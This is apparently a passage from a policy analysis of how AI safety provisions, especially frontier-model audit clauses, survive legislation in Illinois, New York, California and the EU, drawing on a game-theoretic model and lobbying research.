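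Legislators can address complaints about a patchwork of rules by adding an equivalence clause, which accepts compliance with another regime. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have treated a developer's safety protocol as sufficient if the developer accepted the EU's safety requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The risk is that the state's rule then weakens whenever the rule it relies on does.

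Review dates are useful because the technology changes, but they also give opponents a scheduled chance to reopen the text. None of the cases here isolates the effect of review dates. The 2026 AI Omnibus suggests that a duty is most vulnerable between its adoption and the date it takes effect. So does Colorado's replacement of its AI discrimination law before it took effect. According to the dates in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), the House passed the narrower version eight days after its release, which left defenders of the old law very little time.

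The wording of a review clause determines whether a duty survives a legislative deadlock. The duty stays in force if the clause requires a review but keeps the duty until legislators agree on a change, and lapses if the clause makes it expire unless they renew it.

### Binding the developer, the downstream firm or both

In 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted to regulate uses of AI more than the models themselves. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse that choice as a game. A regulator announces minimum safety levels, and a model developer and a downstream firm agree how to split their revenue. The developer then builds the model to some level of safety. The downstream firm adapts it to a particular use and can add safety but not remove it. In the simplest version, the profits are:

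developer = δ·r·β₁ − c₀·β₀²

downstream firm = (1 − δ)·r·β₁ − c₁·(β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the safety level after the developer's work, and β₁ is the final level. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, and the developer gets a share δ of it. The parameters c₀ and c₁ set the two firms' costs. The table applies these formulas with r = c₀ = c₁ = 1 and δ = 1/2.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
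|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream firm must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, downstream firm 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second row shows how a weak rule can backfire. Without any rule, the product reaches 0.5. Under a downstream minimum of 0.4, the developer knows that the downstream firm must reach 0.4 on its own or leave the market, so the developer spends nothing on safety and still collects half the revenue. With these numbers, any downstream minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak threshold backfires whenever the two firms share revenue and costs take this form.

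In the last row, both firms earn more than they would without rules, and the product is twice as safe. A private promise could not achieve this, because once the developer had done its part, the downstream firm would earn more by stopping at 0.75. The law makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some firms call for regulation.

The model poorly explains why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law. That law binds only developers and sets no minimum level of safety, and in the model a minimum for the developer alone reduces its profit. OpenAI gave a simpler reason, that matching state laws could become a national standard. It calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The model also has only one developer, so it cannot show whether a company backs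 a rule to raise its rivals' costs.

The model's most important assumption is that customers pay for safety. That is plausible for a medical screening tool, but most victims of a large cyberattack would not be customers of the AI developer. If a rule raises the developer's safety level by a small amount ε and the final level by 2ε, the developer's profit changes by δ·r·ε − c₀·ε², which is positive only if ε is below δ·r/c₀. As r approaches zero, the range of rules that both firms would welcome disappears. The model also assumes perfect enforcement and treats safety as a single number.

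*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a different result. In its model, downstream rules need not reduce anyone's investment in safety and can increase the developer's, although very strict rules might drive the developer out of the market. Whether downstream rules are predicted to backfire therefore depends on modelling choices that nobody has tested against real firms. Still, the theory gives drafters a reason to be wary of a law that overrides duties on developers and leaves only rules on use.

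### Sponsors, allies and spare text

General research on lobbying suggests that a sponsor should expect to lose at first. Baumgartner and colleagues' *Lobbying and Policy Change* examined 98 US policy issues and found that 60 percent of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference in outcomes, and existing policy had a very large advantage. The data are good for this kind of research, with a random sample of national issues, more than 300 interviews and over 1,200 organisations, according to *Does Money Buy Power* (2007).

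Money may still matter, because existing policy may already reflect what wealthy groups wanted, and a study of policy changes would miss that influence. The Cato Institute's review of the book adds that money secures a place in the process, and that issues affecting the poor never reach the agenda.

This research also found that policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two, in a passage quoted by the Progressive Policy Institute. The audit clause fits this pattern, since it failed in 2024 and 2025 before passing in 2026. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (2015) finds that business is much more likely than other groups to win when nobody opposes it, but less likely than citizen groups to win when somebody does. An outside supporter with little money may therefore achieve most by defending obscure clauses, where business might otherwise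 face no opposition.

Supporters also do better together. Klüver (2013) argues that lobbying success in the EU depends on the information, citizen support and economic power of the whole camp on one side of an issue. Her research covers 56 issues and 2,696 interest groups, but the LSE review of her book notes that it relies on online consultations and the Commission's first proposals, so it is better evidence about early drafts than about trilogues. *Co-operation as currency*, a survey on 50 issues in five European countries, found that groups that actively worked together felt more successful, which is weaker evidence than a change in the law.

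For a frontier-risk provision, the most valuable ally is probably a developer that the rule would bind. Two such developers supported the Illinois bill, which made it hard for trade groups to claim that the duty was unworkable. The drawback is that such allies may seek changes to the bill. Anthropic was among those whose requests shaped the amendments, although the record does not show who asked for what. Audit firms and companies that build on other developers' models also stand to gain, but there is little evidence so far that either group has determined whether a clause survived.

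Making a provision a red line has had mixed results, and it works best when the other side also needs a deal. Parliament's negotiators held out for binding rules on general-purpose models and got them, then lost most of the fight over face recognition. New York's sponsors said they wanted California's law to be a minimum. Governor Hochul sent back a draft that replaced their whole bill with California's text, according to Issie Lapowsky's report in Transformer. This started a ten-day negotiation, The American Prospect reported, and Hochul could still veto the bill if the talks failed. The legislators restored some of the bill's strength but lost the audits.

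Expert backing more reliably helps a bill become law than it helps a particular clause stay in the bill. California's working group gave Newsom a reason to sign SB 53 but could not save the audits it had favoured. In Illinois, the experts' work was narrower and more useful because it addressed the objection most likely to defeat the clause, though this is only one case.

Several cases support having replacement text ready: Parliament's five-minute fallback in a night-time trilogue, Hochul's rewrite, and the Illinois amendments. Whoever brings the text usually sets the terms. But a written fallback can become the expected outcome, as the Council's option to exempt machinery perhaps did in 2026, so a sponsor should keep it private and decide in advance what it must preserve. In an audit clause, conceding the start date and the size of the fines does less damage than conceding the auditor's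 access.

### After the vote

Supporters often stop working on a provision too early. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) announced a win over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed the audit among the law's duties. Amendments passed months later removed it. In the EU, the words "national security" returned to the AI Act's exemptions during the last hours of the trilogue or the drafting that followed. These two cases justify keeping one person assigned to the provision until the final text appears, with a copy of the agreed wording and a contact among the officials editing it.

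Once a duty becomes law, the status quo should favor its defenders. *How long do policy changes matter*, a summary of research on referendums, estimates that a policy's half-life is about 50 years. But policies that attracted more interest after they passed were less durable, and interest in AI rules is very likely to grow.

Patashnik (2008), in *Reforms at Risk*, asks why some reforms last and others unravel. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, he says that durable policies build coalitions with a stake in them, lead firms to make investments that are hard to reverse, and weaken or divide opponents. Airline deregulation in the US did all three. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, recounts that it abolished the agency that had defended the old system, bankrupted the airlines that had gained most from that system, and brought in new ones. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy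 Analysis and Political Sustainability*, therefore advise analysts to ask whether a policy will strengthen or undermine its own support.

By that test, the AI Act's high-risk duties were badly designed. Companies that prepared early got nothing for it, and the missing standards led neutral firms to support delay.

Audit provisions could do better because auditors would gain from defending them. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set criteria for independent verification organisations and require a state register of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills and a software trade association opposed them. California is thus building the profession before requiring developers to use it. Once audit firms have trained staff and registered, they will have a reason to lobby for that requirement. They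 may not lobby for strict audits, though, since the developers will be their customers.

A public body can also defend a rule. New York's oversight office has rule-making power, and Illinois charges developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law, which may protect that work from budget cuts. None of these arrangements has faced a serious attempt at repeal.

### One audit duty, three wordings

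Suppose a sponsor can choose between three versions of an audit clause:

- **Release condition:** "A large developer shall not release a frontier model until an independent auditor has certified that it poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm."
- **Safeguard test:** "Each year an independent auditor shall test whether a large developer's safeguards against catastrophic harm work. The developer shall give the auditor the access it requests, and the auditor shall send the full report to the agency."
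- **Compliance check:** "Each year a large developer shall hire an independent auditor to report whether it has followed its published safety framework. The developer shall publish the report with any redactions it considers necessary."

The fates in the table are inferences from earlier cases.

| Stage | Release condition | Safeguard test | Compliance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | Passes if the sponsor's party is strong | Passes with a later start date | Passes with rules on who may audit |
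| Governor or trilogue | Deleted | Narrowed: "reasonable" access, redacted report | Kept if a large developer supports it |
| Reopening | Nothing left to reopen | Delayed if test methods are not ready | Kept, unless federal law overrides it |

The firmest prediction is that a condition on release will not survive. Legislators passed limits on dangerous releases in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, and both governors stopped them. Negotiators dropped the European Parliament's demand that developers comply before release during the AI Act trilogue. Opponents can call such a clause a licensing system, which is roughly accurate, and a governor can expect bad press if it delays a popular product. A large public incident could change these odds.

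The fate of the safeguard test is harder to predict. In a trilogue, staff would probably weaken the terms of access, and opponents would tell a governor that no accepted test exists. The sponsor's best fallback is to accept a later date and let the auditor choose and explain the method, while insisting that the agency receive the full report. If the first audits take place before anyone reopens the law, it will be harder to argue that they are impossible. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar version, but its sponsors paired that version with pre-emption, and Congress has not passed the Act.

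The compliance check closely follows the Illinois clause, so the prediction about it rests mainly on one law. The check costs a developer little and cannot by itself stop a release. It would be most vulnerable during the wait before the first audit, which in Illinois lasts until 2028 and gives opponents the whole 2027 session to ask for more time.

### The price of a modest clause

Drafters who want a clause to survive usually have to ask for less. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company kept its own promises, not whether those promises would prevent a catastrophe. The company also decides what to redact from the report. DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted version, so officials may be unable to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides a failure. A clean audit of a vague framework could give false reassurance.

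The choice between a safeguard test and a compliance check depends heavily on how passing the weaker provision affects the chances of passing the stronger one. Suppose the safeguard test would reduce risk by 50 units and has a 30 percent chance of becoming law, while the compliance check would reduce it by 15 units and has an 80 percent chance. The safeguard test then has a slightly higher expected value, 15 against 12. But if legislators who pass the compliance check later replace it with the safeguard test with probability p, the expected value of starting with the compliance check rises to 0.8 × (15 + 35p), which exceeds 15 once p is above about 11 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation favors the compliance check because it ignores the chance that a failed safeguard test is reintroduced and passes later.

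Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, told Schweikert that the question was whether such laws lead to stronger ones or lock in a low standard. There is evidence for both. Illinois added audits to the text that California and New York had settled on. But Hochul had used California's law to weaken New York's, and Kudon argued against the Illinois audits, saying all three states should follow the same framework.

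If a drafter can protect only one feature of a modest audit clause, the regulator's right to see the full report is a strong candidate. It adds little to a developer's costs and would let officials learn which safeguards fail. Without it, the next sponsor of a stricter rule will have to make the case using only what the companies chose to publish.
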